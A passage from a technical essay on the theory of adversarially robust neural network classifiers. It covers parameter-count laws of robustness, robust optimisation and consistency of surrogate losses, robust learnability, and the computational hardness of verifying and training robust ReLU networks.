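With $d=784$ and $c=L=1$, the function stays within 0.2 of its average on all but about three in ten million inputs. Suppose each label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A nearly constant function can rarely match both values, so the probability that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains only about $e^p$ noticeably different functions. If $p$ is well below $nd/L^2$, the family is therefore very unlikely to contain even one function that fits.

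In general, this bound on the number of parameters cannot be improved. Bubeck and Sellke fit the data smoothly with a sum of bumps, one centred at each training point, and this function has only $n(d+1)$ parameters.

The law depends on its assumptions, however. Without noise, a smooth function with very few weights may fit perfectly, as $x_1$ does in the example with rules A and B. The law also doesn't apply if training stops at the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping as a way to avoid it, which is consistent with the finding that long adversarial training can reduce robustness on new images. The parameters must also be of moderate size, since a single unbounded parameter could encode a large set of functions in its digits.

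The factor $d$ comes from assuming isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption for bounded data, and the bound falls to about $\sqrt{n/p}$. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) relaxes the assumption to allow heavier tails, such as those of the Laplace distribution. The original bound still holds if a complexity term, roughly $p$ times a logarithmic factor of at least 3.8, is at most $61n$. Above that, the bound weakens to about $\sqrt d\,n/p$, so a Lipschitz constant near 1 is only known to require about $n\sqrt d$ parameters. For MNIST, that is 1.7 million instead of 47 million. Peter proves that this weakening is unavoidable for some distributions, although the proof requires the complexity term to be more than $2^{28}n$.

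Having $nd$ parameters does not guarantee a smooth fit either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which train only their output layer. In the setting studied there, these models stay fragile at any size.

### How many dimensions does an image have?

An MNIST image has 784 pixels but a smaller effective dimension, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and the corners are almost always black. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with the effective dimension in place of $d$. They cite estimates slightly above 10 for MNIST and work with a range that corresponds to 15 to 150, which reduces $nd$ to between 0.9 and 9 million. The same range would give 0.75 to 7.5 million for CIFAR-10.

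They compare this estimate with the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, whose robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million. The estimate fits these results much better than 47 million does, or the old rule of one parameter per example.

Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, and I think it is even weaker than it looks. For a perfect fit, $\varepsilon=\sigma^2$, and the law requires only $\sigma^2nd$ parameters. They suggest interpreting $\sigma^2$ as the error rate of good ordinary models, about 2% on MNIST. This alone reduces the requirement from 47 million parameters to 0.9 million. Correcting the dimension as well reduces it to between 18,000 and 180,000. The experiments are compatible with any of these lower bounds, so we can't use them to determine which dimension is right.

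Their prediction for ImageNet depends just as heavily on the dimension. Assuming an effective dimension of a few thousand, they estimate that robust networks need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. They also cite an estimate of the dimension of about 40, which for 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached. But they warn that data confined to a small region can behave as if it had a higher dimension, so 40 may be too low.

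### The average distance to the boundary

In their 2026 extension of the law to classifiers, von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability, written here as $S(f)$, which is the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary. They need a different measure because a classifier's Lipschitz constant is infinite. The Lipschitz constant of the score before the threshold isn't a good substitute, because dividing the score by 100 also divides the constant by 100 without changing any answer.

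Let $R^*$ be the lowest error rate on new data that any classifier in the family achieves. If the training error is at most $R^*-\varepsilon$, then with high probability

$$S(f)<\max\Big\{\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{cp}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\ln\frac{6K}{\varepsilon}}\Big\},$$

where $c$ is the constant from isoperimetry and $K$ is an unspecified constant. The theorem requires enough examples, $p\ge n$ and some regularity of the decision regions. When the first term dominates, allowing ten times the average distance takes a hundred times as many parameters. High stability requires on the order of $nd$.

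Here the family of classifiers is finite, and $p$ is the logarithm of its size. The finiteness assumption still covers networks stored with 32-bit weights, where each weight adds at most $32\ln2\approx22$ to $p$.

When weights are continuous, a tiny change in them can flip every answer, as when $w$ passes through zero in the score $w\tanh(x)$. For such families, von Berg and colleagues instead bound the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio never exceeds the true distance to the boundary, because the score cannot reach zero within a shorter distance.

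How informative the bound is depends on $\varepsilon$, which cannot exceed $R^*$. If the best classifier is wrong on 2% of new MNIST images, then $3K/\varepsilon$ is at least $150K$. Even with $p=n$, the first term is above $5K\sqrt c$, although the inputs only have length about 1. The theorem is then uninformative unless the constants are small. It is more informative on hard problems, where networks fit the training data far better than any network can predict new data.

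Von Berg and colleagues tested fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks to at least 99% training accuracy and excluded the narrowest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, which did not reach it. They estimated the distance to the decision boundary by strengthening an attack until the network's answer changed, which overestimates the distance if the attack misses a closer point. Stability rose with width and then levelled off, much as test accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected networks reached a test accuracy of only about 50%.

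These results support the trend but don't test the threshold. By my count, the largest fully connected network had about 31 million weights on MNIST and 36 million on CIFAR-10, both less than $nd$. Stability levelled off before the networks reached that size. This could reflect a lower effective dimension or, as the researchers suggest, that the best classifier available has a finite average distance to its boundary. In a further test on Gaussian data, they raised the variance, which weakens isoperimetry, and the widest networks became less stable.

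### Robustness on new data

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, consider the robust test error. This is the share of new inputs for which some allowed perturbation makes the network wrong. They construct data whose two classes lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart and which a linear classifier separates perfectly. Yet any ReLU network with fewer than about

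$$(2\epsilon)^{-(d-1)/6}$$

weights has a robust test error above a fixed positive constant. This holds for perturbations of size $a\epsilon$, for any $a$ between 0 and 1, however small. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and 784 inputs, the bound is about $10^{130}$.

The construction resembles the 2021 problem of Bastounis and colleagues, in which a tiny second coordinate revealed the class. It divides each of the first $d-1$ inputs into ten levels and assigns each of the $10^{d-1}$ grid points to an arbitrary class. The last input is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below for the other. A linear classifier can therefore use the last input alone, and a fast algorithm can learn this classifier from a number of examples proportional to $d$. But a perturbation can set the last input to exactly 1/2. A robust network must then determine the class from the other inputs, which means storing an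 arbitrary table with $10^{d-1}$ entries. A network with $p$ weights can produce every labelling of only about $p^2$ points, so the robust network must be exponentially large in $d$.

Li and colleagues conjecture that this is why robust accuracy is so much lower on test images than on training images. I doubt it explains much for photographs. They assign classes arbitrarily to neighbouring grid points, whereas similar photographs usually show the same thing. People also recognise slightly perturbed images using roughly $10^{14}$ brain connections, far fewer than $10^{130}$.

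The bound is also much smaller for data of low effective dimension. For data on a curved surface of dimension $k$, Li and colleagues prove that a network size exponential in $k$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough under a technical condition. Their lower bound is on the order of $(2\epsilon\sqrt{d/k})^{-k/2}$. With $k=10$, $d=784$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, this is about 2, which is too small to rule out any practical network.

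### Why the counts differ

| Task | Known size | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit the training points | About $\sqrt n$ | 245 | 224 |
| Also stay constant in balls up to the largest possible radius | At most about $12nd$ nonzero weights | 565 million | 1.8 billion |
| Fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant near 1 | At least about $nd$ | 47 million | 154 million |
| Fit noisy labels with a large average distance to the boundary | At least about $nd$ | 47 million | 154 million |
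| Be robust on new data, in the worst case with $\epsilon=0.05$ | At least about $(2\epsilon)^{-(d-1)/6}$ | $10^{130}$ | $10^{511}$ |

If a function equals 1 or −1 at every training point and has Lipschitz constant $L$, its sign cannot change within distance $1/L$ of any of them. But robust memorisation doesn't require a small Lipschitz constant, because the function can be very steep between the balls around the training points. The law of robustness therefore doesn't show that robust memorisation needs $nd$ weights, and whether it needs that many when the balls have large radii is still open.

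The average distance to the decision boundary can be large even if a few points are very fragile. It also depends only on where the classifier's answer changes, not on whether the answer is correct, so a classifier can be confidently wrong on new data and still score well.

Robustness on new data requires a much larger network than robustness on the training set because the training set covers almost none of the possible inputs. In the construction of Li and colleagues, 60,000 examples give the values of 60,000 entries in a table of $10^{783}$ entries. A network with about $12nd$ nonzero weights can be correct throughout a ball around each of those examples even if its outputs for the rest of the table are no better than chance.

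The 2021 question is about robust memorisation, which means being accurate and stable on a given finite data set. A network of size proportional to $nd$ is always enough for this, so network size is a much smaller obstacle than the exponential bounds suggest, however hard it is to find the weights by training.

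## Do stable, accurate networks solve a robust optimisation problem?

Stable, accurate networks solve the robust optimisation problem on a finite data set. Such a network answers correctly throughout the ball around every data point, so its robust loss is zero, the lowest possible value. However, a network that solves the problem for its training examples may still fail on other inputs.

### The argument for a finite data set

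Take $m$ data points $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1, and suppose the true class is constant within distance $\epsilon$ of each point. A network $\phi$ answers 1 where its output is above 1/2 and 0 where it is below, and an output of exactly 1/2 counts as wrong. With the squared loss, the average robust loss is

$$R(\phi)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(\phi(x_i+\delta)-y_i\big)^2.$$

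Stable, accurate networks minimise this loss:

1. Suppose that $\phi$ equals $y_i$ throughout the ball around $x_i$, for every $i$.
2. Every squared difference is then zero, so $R(\phi)=0$.
3. Squares are never negative, so no network has a lower robust loss.
4. Therefore $\phi$ minimises $R$ over every class of networks that contains it.

The stable networks Bastounis and colleagues construct satisfy the first condition at the radius their theorem guarantees. If a network's output is on the correct side of 1/2 throughout the balls but not always equal to 0 or 1, an extra layer of two neurons can steepen it until it is.

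The converse also holds:

1. Suppose that $\phi$ gives a wrong answer somewhere in the ball around one of the points.
2. Its output there differs from the label by at least 1/2, so the worst squared difference at that point is at least 1/4.
3. Therefore $R(\phi)\ge 1/(4m)$.
4. Any network with a robust loss below $1/(4m)$ is thus accurate and stable at every data point.

With 1,000 data points, the robust loss has to be below 0.00025. If the loss is higher, the share of points with a wrong answer in their ball is still at most $4R(\phi)$, so a robust loss of 0.01 leaves at most 4% of the points unsafe.

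So if the class contains a network that is exactly right in every ball, every approximate minimiser with a tolerance below $1/(4m)$ is stable and accurate. This answers the first part of the 2021 question for finite data sets. Minimising the ordinary loss does not guarantee stability, since fragile rules like rule B can also bring it to zero.

With cross-entropy, there are only approximate minimisers. If a stable network $\phi$ outputs exactly 0 or 1 in the balls, the score $\kappa(\phi-\tfrac12)$ has a robust loss of $\ln(1+e^{-\kappa/2})$, which approaches zero as $\kappa$ grows but never reaches it. A wrong answer has a loss of at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so with 1,000 data points, an average loss below 0.00069, which $\kappa=15$ achieves, ensures that none are misclassified.

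The argument is close to circular, because the robust loss is largely a restatement of what "stable and accurate" means. The argument does identify the tolerance we need, but it assumes that the class contains a suitable network and doesn't help us find one.

### The size has to enter the problem

The assumption about the class can fail. In the six-point version of the 2021 problem, every network with two hidden neurons errs near at least one point with perturbations of 0.001, so its robust loss is at least $\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14\approx0.042$. With twelve neurons, the minimum robust loss is zero. More generally, if a fixed architecture must fail near $q$ of the $m$ data points, its robust loss is at least $q/(4m)$ for any radius that covers the harmful perturbations.

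One remedy is to choose the architecture after seeing the data, as in Yu and colleagues' construction.

Alternatively, the number of neurons $N$ can be one of the decisions, at a small price $\lambda$ per neuron:

$$\min_{N,\,\phi}\; R(\phi)+\lambda N.$$

If some network with $N_0$ neurons has zero robust loss, the minimum of the objective is at most $\lambda N_0$. A network that errs in at least one ball has an objective value of at least $1/(4m)$. Every minimiser is therefore stable and accurate whenever $\lambda<1/(4mN_0)$. For the six points and twelve neurons, any $\lambda$ below $1/288$ is small enough.

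Robust optimisation usually fixes the number of variables in advance, but here it has to depend on the data.

### The best network of a fixed size

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prove that a robust minimiser exists for any fixed width and depth if every weight must lie between $-E$ and $E$. The main reason is that the worst-case loss changes continuously with the weights, and a continuous function on a closed, bounded set reaches its minimum. Without the bound on the weights, the loss in the cross-entropy example above can keep decreasing forever.

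They describe training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The classifier chooses a network, then the adversary chooses perturbations with full knowledge of that network. The order matters, as the following losses show (they are a shifted version of an example by Gao and colleagues):

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 |

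If the classifier moves first, its loss can be 1 with either network. If the adversary moves first, it chooses attack 2, and the classifier responds with network A and loses 0.5. If both move at once and may randomise, the classifier plays A two-thirds of the time and has an expected loss of 0.67. Robust training corresponds to the first case, which is the worst for the classifier. Choosing at random between several networks can therefore help, as long as the adversary cannot see which one was drawn.

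Gao and colleagues also claim that robust training with the margin loss gives the largest possible robust accuracy for the architecture. The margin loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. Their proof moves from this loss to the number of errors without justification, and the claim is false in general. Consider a linear classifier with score $wx+b$, where $w$ and $b$ lie between −1 and 1. There are "plus" points at 0.8 and 0.9 and a "minus" point at 0.2, and each may move by 0.1. The average worst-case margin is

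$$0.5\,w+\tfrac13 b-0.1\,|w|,$$

which is largest at $w=b=1$. That classifier answers "plus" everywhere and gets the third point wrong. With $w=1$ and $b=-0.5$, all three points are safe, but the average margin is only 0.23 instead of 0.73. The margin loss rewards extra confidence on easy points, which can outweigh a mistake elsewhere.

Their experiments also suggest that networks with similar robust accuracy can differ in clean accuracy. They took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and retrained it on unperturbed images, letting the weights change by at most 3%. Clean accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 40.1%.

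### The best classifier for a whole distribution

The robust risk of a classifier is the probability that it is wrong on some allowed perturbation of a new example. If the true class is constant within a fixed distance $R$ of every possible data point, the finite-sample argument also applies here. Liu and Hansen's theorem then gives a single network that is correct everywhere within about $R/2$ of every possible data point. This network has zero robust risk at that radius, so it minimises the robust risk.

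When the classes overlap or lie too close together, no classifier has zero robust risk, and it is no longer obvious that a best one exists. Without perturbations, we can find the best classifier by choosing the more likely class at each input. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, point out that this method fails under perturbations, because the class chosen at one input affects the robust risk at every data point that a perturbation can move to that input.

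For example, let the inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with class 1 between 0.45 and 0.55 and class 0 elsewhere. Perturbations may be as large as 0.1. A classifier that reproduces the true classes has an ordinary error of zero but a robust risk of 30%, because an attacker can push every class-1 point out of the middle interval and push class-0 points within 0.1 of that interval into it. A classifier that always answers 0 has a robust risk of only 10%, so the robust optimum misclassifies all of class 1.

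Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, explain this preference geometrically. An attack succeeds if the classifier is already wrong, or if it is right but the decision boundary is within reach. The robust risk is the ordinary error plus the probability that a point is classified correctly but lies within reach of the boundary. They show that this probability acts as a measure of the boundary's length, or perimeter, that includes a strip around it. Minimising the robust risk therefore amounts to regularisation that penalises long boundaries, much as robust linear regression penalises large weights.

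The robust optimisation problem always has a minimiser in the standard two-class setting, according to *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024). Awasthi and colleagues gave sufficient conditions for an optimal classifier to exist when the perturbations form a ball. Bungert and colleagues proved that there are smallest and largest optimal classifiers, as well as ones that are regular in a suitable sense. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) treat more than two classes in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*. These results allow any measurable classifier, though, so an optimal one need not be a neural network of any finite size.

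### Does a convenient loss lead to the robust optimum?

Training cannot minimise the number of errors directly, because small changes in the weights do not change that number. It instead minimises a substitute loss $\ell(yf(x))$, where $f$ is the classifier's score and $y$ is 1 or −1. A substitute is consistent if the error rate always approaches its minimum as the average loss approaches its own. For ordinary classification, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as the logistic and hinge losses do.

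Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution under attack. In their counterexample, all inputs lie within distance $\epsilon$ of the origin, and both classes are equally likely at every input. Always answering "plus" gives a robust risk of 50%, the best possible. A classifier whose score is 0.01 everywhere except at the origin, where it is −0.01, has a robust risk of 100%, because an attacker can move any "plus" example to the origin and any "minus" example away from it.

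The worst-case average logistic loss for this score is about 0.698, only slightly above the minimum of 0.693. As the score's two values approach zero, the loss approaches its minimum while the robust risk stays at 100%. All convex losses have this problem, because a score of zero is always optimal for them when the classes are evenly mixed, and tiny scores of either sign are almost as good.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. A continuous, non-increasing loss that tends to zero is consistent under attack for every distribution if and only if

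$$\min_{\alpha}\;\tfrac12\big(\ell(\alpha)+\ell(-\alpha)\big)<\ell(0).$$

For a convex loss, the left-hand side is at least $\ell(0)$. A loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin goes from 0 to 1, and is flat outside that range, satisfies the condition, since $\tfrac12(0+1)<1$. In the counterexample, its worst-case average is 1 for the bad score and 0.5 for a confident constant answer. Such a loss is harder to optimise because its slope is zero at badly misclassified examples, so they have no effect on a gradient step.

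This inconsistency does not affect the stable networks in the 2021 question. If zero robust risk is possible, each robust mistake has a worst-case loss of at least $\ell(0)$, so the robust risk is at most the average worst-case loss divided by $\ell(0)$. The finite-sample argument used the same idea. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proves similar bounds for harder cases, including some distribution-dependent bounds for convex losses.

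Even when the classes overlap, convex losses may usually be fine. For data with a probability density, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) links consistency to whether the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique, meaning that any classifier between two optimal ones is also optimal. The counterexample violates this condition because "always plus" and "always minus" are both optimal, but the classifier that singles out the origin lies between them and is as bad as possible. Frank considers such cases "rather atypical".

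The guarantees are weaker for a restricted class of classifiers, such as networks with a fixed architecture. According to *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), minimising a convex loss over such a class can give an error rate close to 100% even when another classifier in the class makes almost no errors. This can happen even without an attack. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) describes progress on restricted classes, including conditions under which some nonconvex losses work for linear classifiers under attack. For deep networks, the safest test is still whether the robust loss is close to zero, because reducing the loss without bringing it close to zero may not reduce errors.

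### From the sample to new data

In ordinary learning, a classifier that fits enough training examples also does well on new ones if its class has finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that robust learning can fail even when the VC dimension is 1, if the learner must choose a classifier from the class.

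A version of their construction uses 300 points, all labelled "plus", with separate balls around them. Each classifier in the class labels every input "plus" except one hidden spot in each of 100 balls, and no two classifiers share a hidden spot. The class has VC dimension at most 1, because no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels. But an attacker needs only one hidden spot in a ball to change the label, so each classifier is unsafe at 100 of the 300 points.

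Now let the data come from only 200 of these points. Some classifier has all its hidden spots near the other 100, so its robust risk is zero. A learner who sees 100 examples can choose a classifier that is safe at all of them, but has no information about which unseen points are among the 200. At least half of the unseen points are, so on average over the possible choices of the 200, the learner's classifier is unsafe on at least 25% of new examples, even though its robust training loss is zero.

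Larger versions of this construction make learning fail even with larger samples. Montasser and colleagues combine all the versions into one class that no proper learner, meaning one that always returns a member of the class, can learn robustly, however much data it has. Minimising the robust loss over a class is a proper method, so it can solve the robust problem perfectly on the training data and still fail on new data. This resembles robust overfitting in adversarial training, although the theorem does not show that hidden spots of this kind cause it.

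A learner can do much better if it may choose a classifier outside the class. In the example, a majority vote of any three of the classifiers is right everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any given input. Montasser and colleagues prove that every class of finite VC dimension $d$ has a majority vote that works, but the number of examples in their bound can grow exponentially with $d$.

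Two papers show that robust learning does not need this exponential number of examples. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) both train robust minimisers on random subsets of the data and combine their predictions by voting. Montasser's method needs a number of examples proportional to $d$ when zero robust risk is possible. Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain the best possible rate both in that case and in general. In the worst case, robust learning therefore needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, whatever the perturbation sets are.

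For the first case, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a classifier on every subset of the $m$ examples and let all the classifiers vote. They then leave out one example at a time and check whether the vote of the classifiers trained without it fails somewhere in that example's perturbation set. If this happens for $q$ examples, they fix one perturbation for each at which the vote fails.

- Half of all subsets omit a given example, and at least half of those lead to a classifier that fails at its bad perturbation. So at least a quarter of all subsets fail there.
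- A subset that contains the example never fails there, because its classifier has zero robust loss on that example. Each failure therefore reveals an omitted example.
- A particular pattern of $r$ failures can only come from subsets that omit the same $r$ examples, which is a fraction $2^{-r}$ of all subsets.
- A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce only about $(eq/d)^d$ patterns. If $q$ were large, these would be too few to account for all the failures.

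Comparing the numbers gives $q\le60d$, so the expected robust risk on a new example is at most about $60d/m$, which is 1% for $d=10$ and $m=60{,}000$ examples.

Voting works because a single robust minimiser may fail somewhere in almost every ball, whereas an attacker must find a single input on which at least half of the classifiers fail. Voting can require many classifiers. Montasser proves that any method using fewer than $d^*$ robust minimisers can have a robust risk above 20% with probability at least one third, however much data it has. Here $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which is similar to $d$ for linear classifiers but can reach $2^{d+1}-1$, or 2,047 for $d=10$.

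A vote among neural networks is itself a larger network that runs the original ones side by side. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting may play a similar role to the extra weights in the laws of robustness, though they prove no equivalence. If so, size would matter both for fitting the training data robustly and for staying robust on new data.

The complete failure shown in 2019 cannot occur for one fixed ReLU architecture with ordinary $\ell^2$ or $\ell^\infty$ balls. A fixed formula in polynomial inequalities describes whether a ball contains a mistake, so the family of sets it defines has finite VC dimension. This meets a condition that Montasser and colleagues state for a single robust minimiser to learn from enough examples, but the number needed could be far larger than any available dataset.

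The 2026 bounds don't solve this problem for large networks. An architecture that can fit every possible labelling of its $m$ training points has a VC dimension $d$ of at least $m$, so the bound of $60d/m$ is at least 60, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. This applies to every architecture that guarantees zero robust loss on any well-separated data set. A theory that also guarantees robustness on new photographs would have to use some property of photographs that arbitrary labelled points lack.

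## How hard is it to find a robust network?

Finding a harmful perturbation is NP-complete, and finding robust weights is widely believed to be even harder in the worst case. Results of this kind assume exact data and describe how the running time grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm with unlimited time could solve all the ReLU problems below, but for some training problems with inexact data, no algorithm exists.

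### Ordinary training

Fitting a network to data can be hard even without perturbations. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) study networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and two outputs. They prove that deciding whether some choice of weights fits the data exactly is ∃ℝ-complete, so it is as hard as finding real solutions of polynomial systems. With a single output, the problem is only NP-complete.

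The second output matters because it leaves products of unknown weights in the problem. With one output, a neuron contributes $c\,\rho(w^\top x+b)$, and we can absorb the size of $c$ into $w$ and $b$, leaving only its sign. Once we guess these signs and which data points activate each neuron, finding an exact fit is a linear problem. With two outputs, the neuron contributes $c_1\rho(w^\top x+b)$ to one and $c_2\rho(w^\top x+b)$ to the other. We can absorb the size of only one of these factors, so the other still multiplies unknown weights. For some data sets of whole numbers, every exact fit needs irrational weights.

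Bertschinger and colleagues point out several limits of their theorem. In practice a small error is usually acceptable, and approximate training may be easier. They suspect that approximate training is in NP, but knew of no proof. Their hard cases also need a network that is small relative to the data, because a network with more hidden neurons than data points can fit any consistent labels exactly. Gradient descent also trains networks with millions of neurons, though usually without guarantees.

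### Is there a harmful perturbation?

Even after training, it is hard to check whether any allowed perturbation changes the network's answer at a given input, just as it was hard to check the robust constraint that led to the maximum cut problem. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that a more general problem, deciding whether some input in one region leads to an output in another, is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in the proof. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that the problem remains NP-complete for perturbations around a single input.

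All these proofs turn a logical formula into a network. Take three variables, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each either true or false, and the formula

$$(b\text{ or }c)\;\text{and}\;(\text{not }a\text{ or not }b)\;\text{and}\;(\text{not }a\text{ or not }c).$$

Making $b$ true and the other two variables false satisfies the formula. With three variables, we can try all eight combinations. For long formulas with three variables in each bracket, deciding whether some combination works is NP-complete.

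Now write 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron $\rho(1-b-c)$ outputs 1 if the first bracket is false and 0 if it is true. The neurons $\rho(a+b-1)$ and $\rho(a+c-1)$ do the same for the other two. Inputs need not be 0 or 1, however, and setting all three to 0.5 also avoids every penalty. The original proof by Katz and colleagues had a similar gap, because its test for truth values accepted every number between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange close the gap by rewarding inputs that are far from 0.5:

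$$N=|a-\tfrac12|+|b-\tfrac12|+|c-\tfrac12|-\rho(1-b-c)-\rho(a+b-1)-\rho(a+c-1).$$

Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so this network has nine neurons in one hidden layer.

As in Marro and Lombardi's proof, we start with every input at 0.5 and allow $\ell^\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.5, which can move each input anywhere between 0 and 1. The network answers "plus" if $N$ is above 1 and "minus" otherwise. At the starting point $N=0$, so the answer is "minus". Perturbing the input to $(0,1,0)$ raises $N$ to 1.5 and changes the answer to "plus".

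If no combination satisfied the formula, $N$ could never exceed 0.5. Every combination would then incur at least one penalty, and moving inputs away from 0 or 1 lowers the reward by at least as much as it lowers any single penalty. A harmful perturbation therefore exists exactly when some combination satisfies the formula, and the same holds for longer formulas with a suitable threshold. (Marro and Lombardi's own network instead rounds each input to 0 or 1 with very steep steps, which requires inputs of limited precision.)

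Sälzer and Lange also show that the difficulty comes from not knowing which ReLU neurons are active. Once we know that, the rest is a linear problem, so $k$ neurons lead to at most $2^k$ linear problems. This bound is 512 for the nine-neuron network and about $2\times10^{90}$ for each of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues checked, which have 300 ReLU neurons each. Their algorithm still proved several properties of these networks because it could ignore many of the neurons during the search.

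Deciding whether a network has no harmful perturbation is coNP-complete. So unless NP equals coNP, some stable networks have no short proof of stability that an algorithm could check quickly. A successful attack, by contrast, is easy to verify by running the network on the perturbed input.

### Are there robust weights?

Robust training sets the weights before the attacker chooses a perturbation. Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ₂P-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has weights that make it robust at one input. Their reduction turns some of the variables in a Boolean formula into weights and leaves the others as inputs.

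In the example, let $a$ be a weight that training can set to 0 or 1, while $b$ and $c$ are inputs that start at 0.5. Without the reward for $a$, the network is

$$N_a(b,c)=|b-\tfrac12|+|c-\tfrac12|-\rho(1-b-c)-\rho(b+a-1)-\rho(c+a-1),$$

and it answers "plus" if the output is above 0.5. For both values of $a$, the answer at the starting point is "minus".

| Weight | Highest output under any perturbation | Can an attacker flip the answer? |
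| --- | --- | --- |
| $a=0$ | 1, for instance at $b=1$, $c=0$ | Yes |
| $a=1$ | 0 | No |

With $a=1$, the formula requires $b$ or $c$ to be true and also requires both to be false, so no perturbation can satisfy it. Robust weights exist because there is an $a$ such that, for all $b$ and $c$, the formula is false. The min-max problem has the same structure:

$$\min_{a\in\{0,1\}}\;\max_{0\le b,c\le1}\;N_a(b,c)=0<\tfrac12.$$

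"There is a weight" corresponds to the minimum, and "for all perturbations" corresponds to the maximum. Even a tool that instantly found the worst perturbation would evaluate only one setting of the weights at a time, and 50 weights that can each be 0 or 1 have about $10^{15}$ settings.

The theorem depends heavily on which weights training may change. In the reduction, only the weights that stand for variables are free, and they must be 0 or 1. If training could change every weight, it could make the output constant, like rule C, and the network would be robust at any input. Only the restriction on the weights rules this out, because the theorem does not require accuracy.

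Requiring an exact fit to the data would also rule out constant networks. Robust training with real-valued weights would then be at least as hard as ordinary training, since the two are the same at radius zero. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), Zhang proved in 1992 that ordinary training is ∃ℝ-complete when some weights are fixed in advance. Thirty years later, Bertschinger and colleagues proved the same for fully connected ReLU networks whose weights are all free.

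Yu and colleagues' algorithm constructs a robust network in polynomial time for any separated finite data set, provided the architecture may grow with the data. Their proof certifies the network's robustness at every training point. The hardness results concern searches within a fixed architecture.

### Networks that are easy to certify

Since certifying an arbitrary network is hard, one could look for networks that are easy to certify. Interval analysis is one of the least computationally demanding methods. It replaces each input by the range of values it may take, then computes a range for every neuron in turn. The final range always contains the true one, but it can be much too wide.

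How wide it is depends on how the network computes its function. Consider two networks,

$$1-\rho(x)+\rho(x-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho(1-\rho(x)).$$

Both networks output 1 for negative $x$, fall to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stay at 0 after that. For $x$ between 0 and 2, the true outputs range from 0 to 1. Interval analysis gives exactly this range for the second network, but gives −1 to 2 for the first because it treats $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(x-1)$ as if they varied independently, although both depend on the same $x$.

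*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance $\delta$, some ReLU network has interval bounds within $\delta$ of the function's true range on every box of inputs. So if a continuous function classifies the data robustly, with some margin, then some ReLU network does too, and interval analysis can certify its robustness. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends this result to most common activation functions.

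Both proofs cover the input region with a grid and build the network from bumps on it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even ten grid points per pixel would make $10^{784}$ points. Baader and colleagues say that they do not provide a training method.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no efficient construction works in general unless P equals NP. Suppose a network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to know its lowest and highest outputs to within $\delta$. If $\delta$ is at least 0.5, we can answer 0.5 for both without looking at the network. For any smaller $\delta$, the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.

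The nine-neuron network shows why. Its output reaches 1.5 if some combination satisfies the formula and otherwise stays at or below 0.5, so $\rho(N-0.5)$ has a maximum of either 1 or 0. We can determine whether the formula can be satisfied from any estimate of this maximum that is off by less than 0.5. If an efficient algorithm could convert every network into one with tight interval bounds, interval analysis of the new network would give such an estimate.

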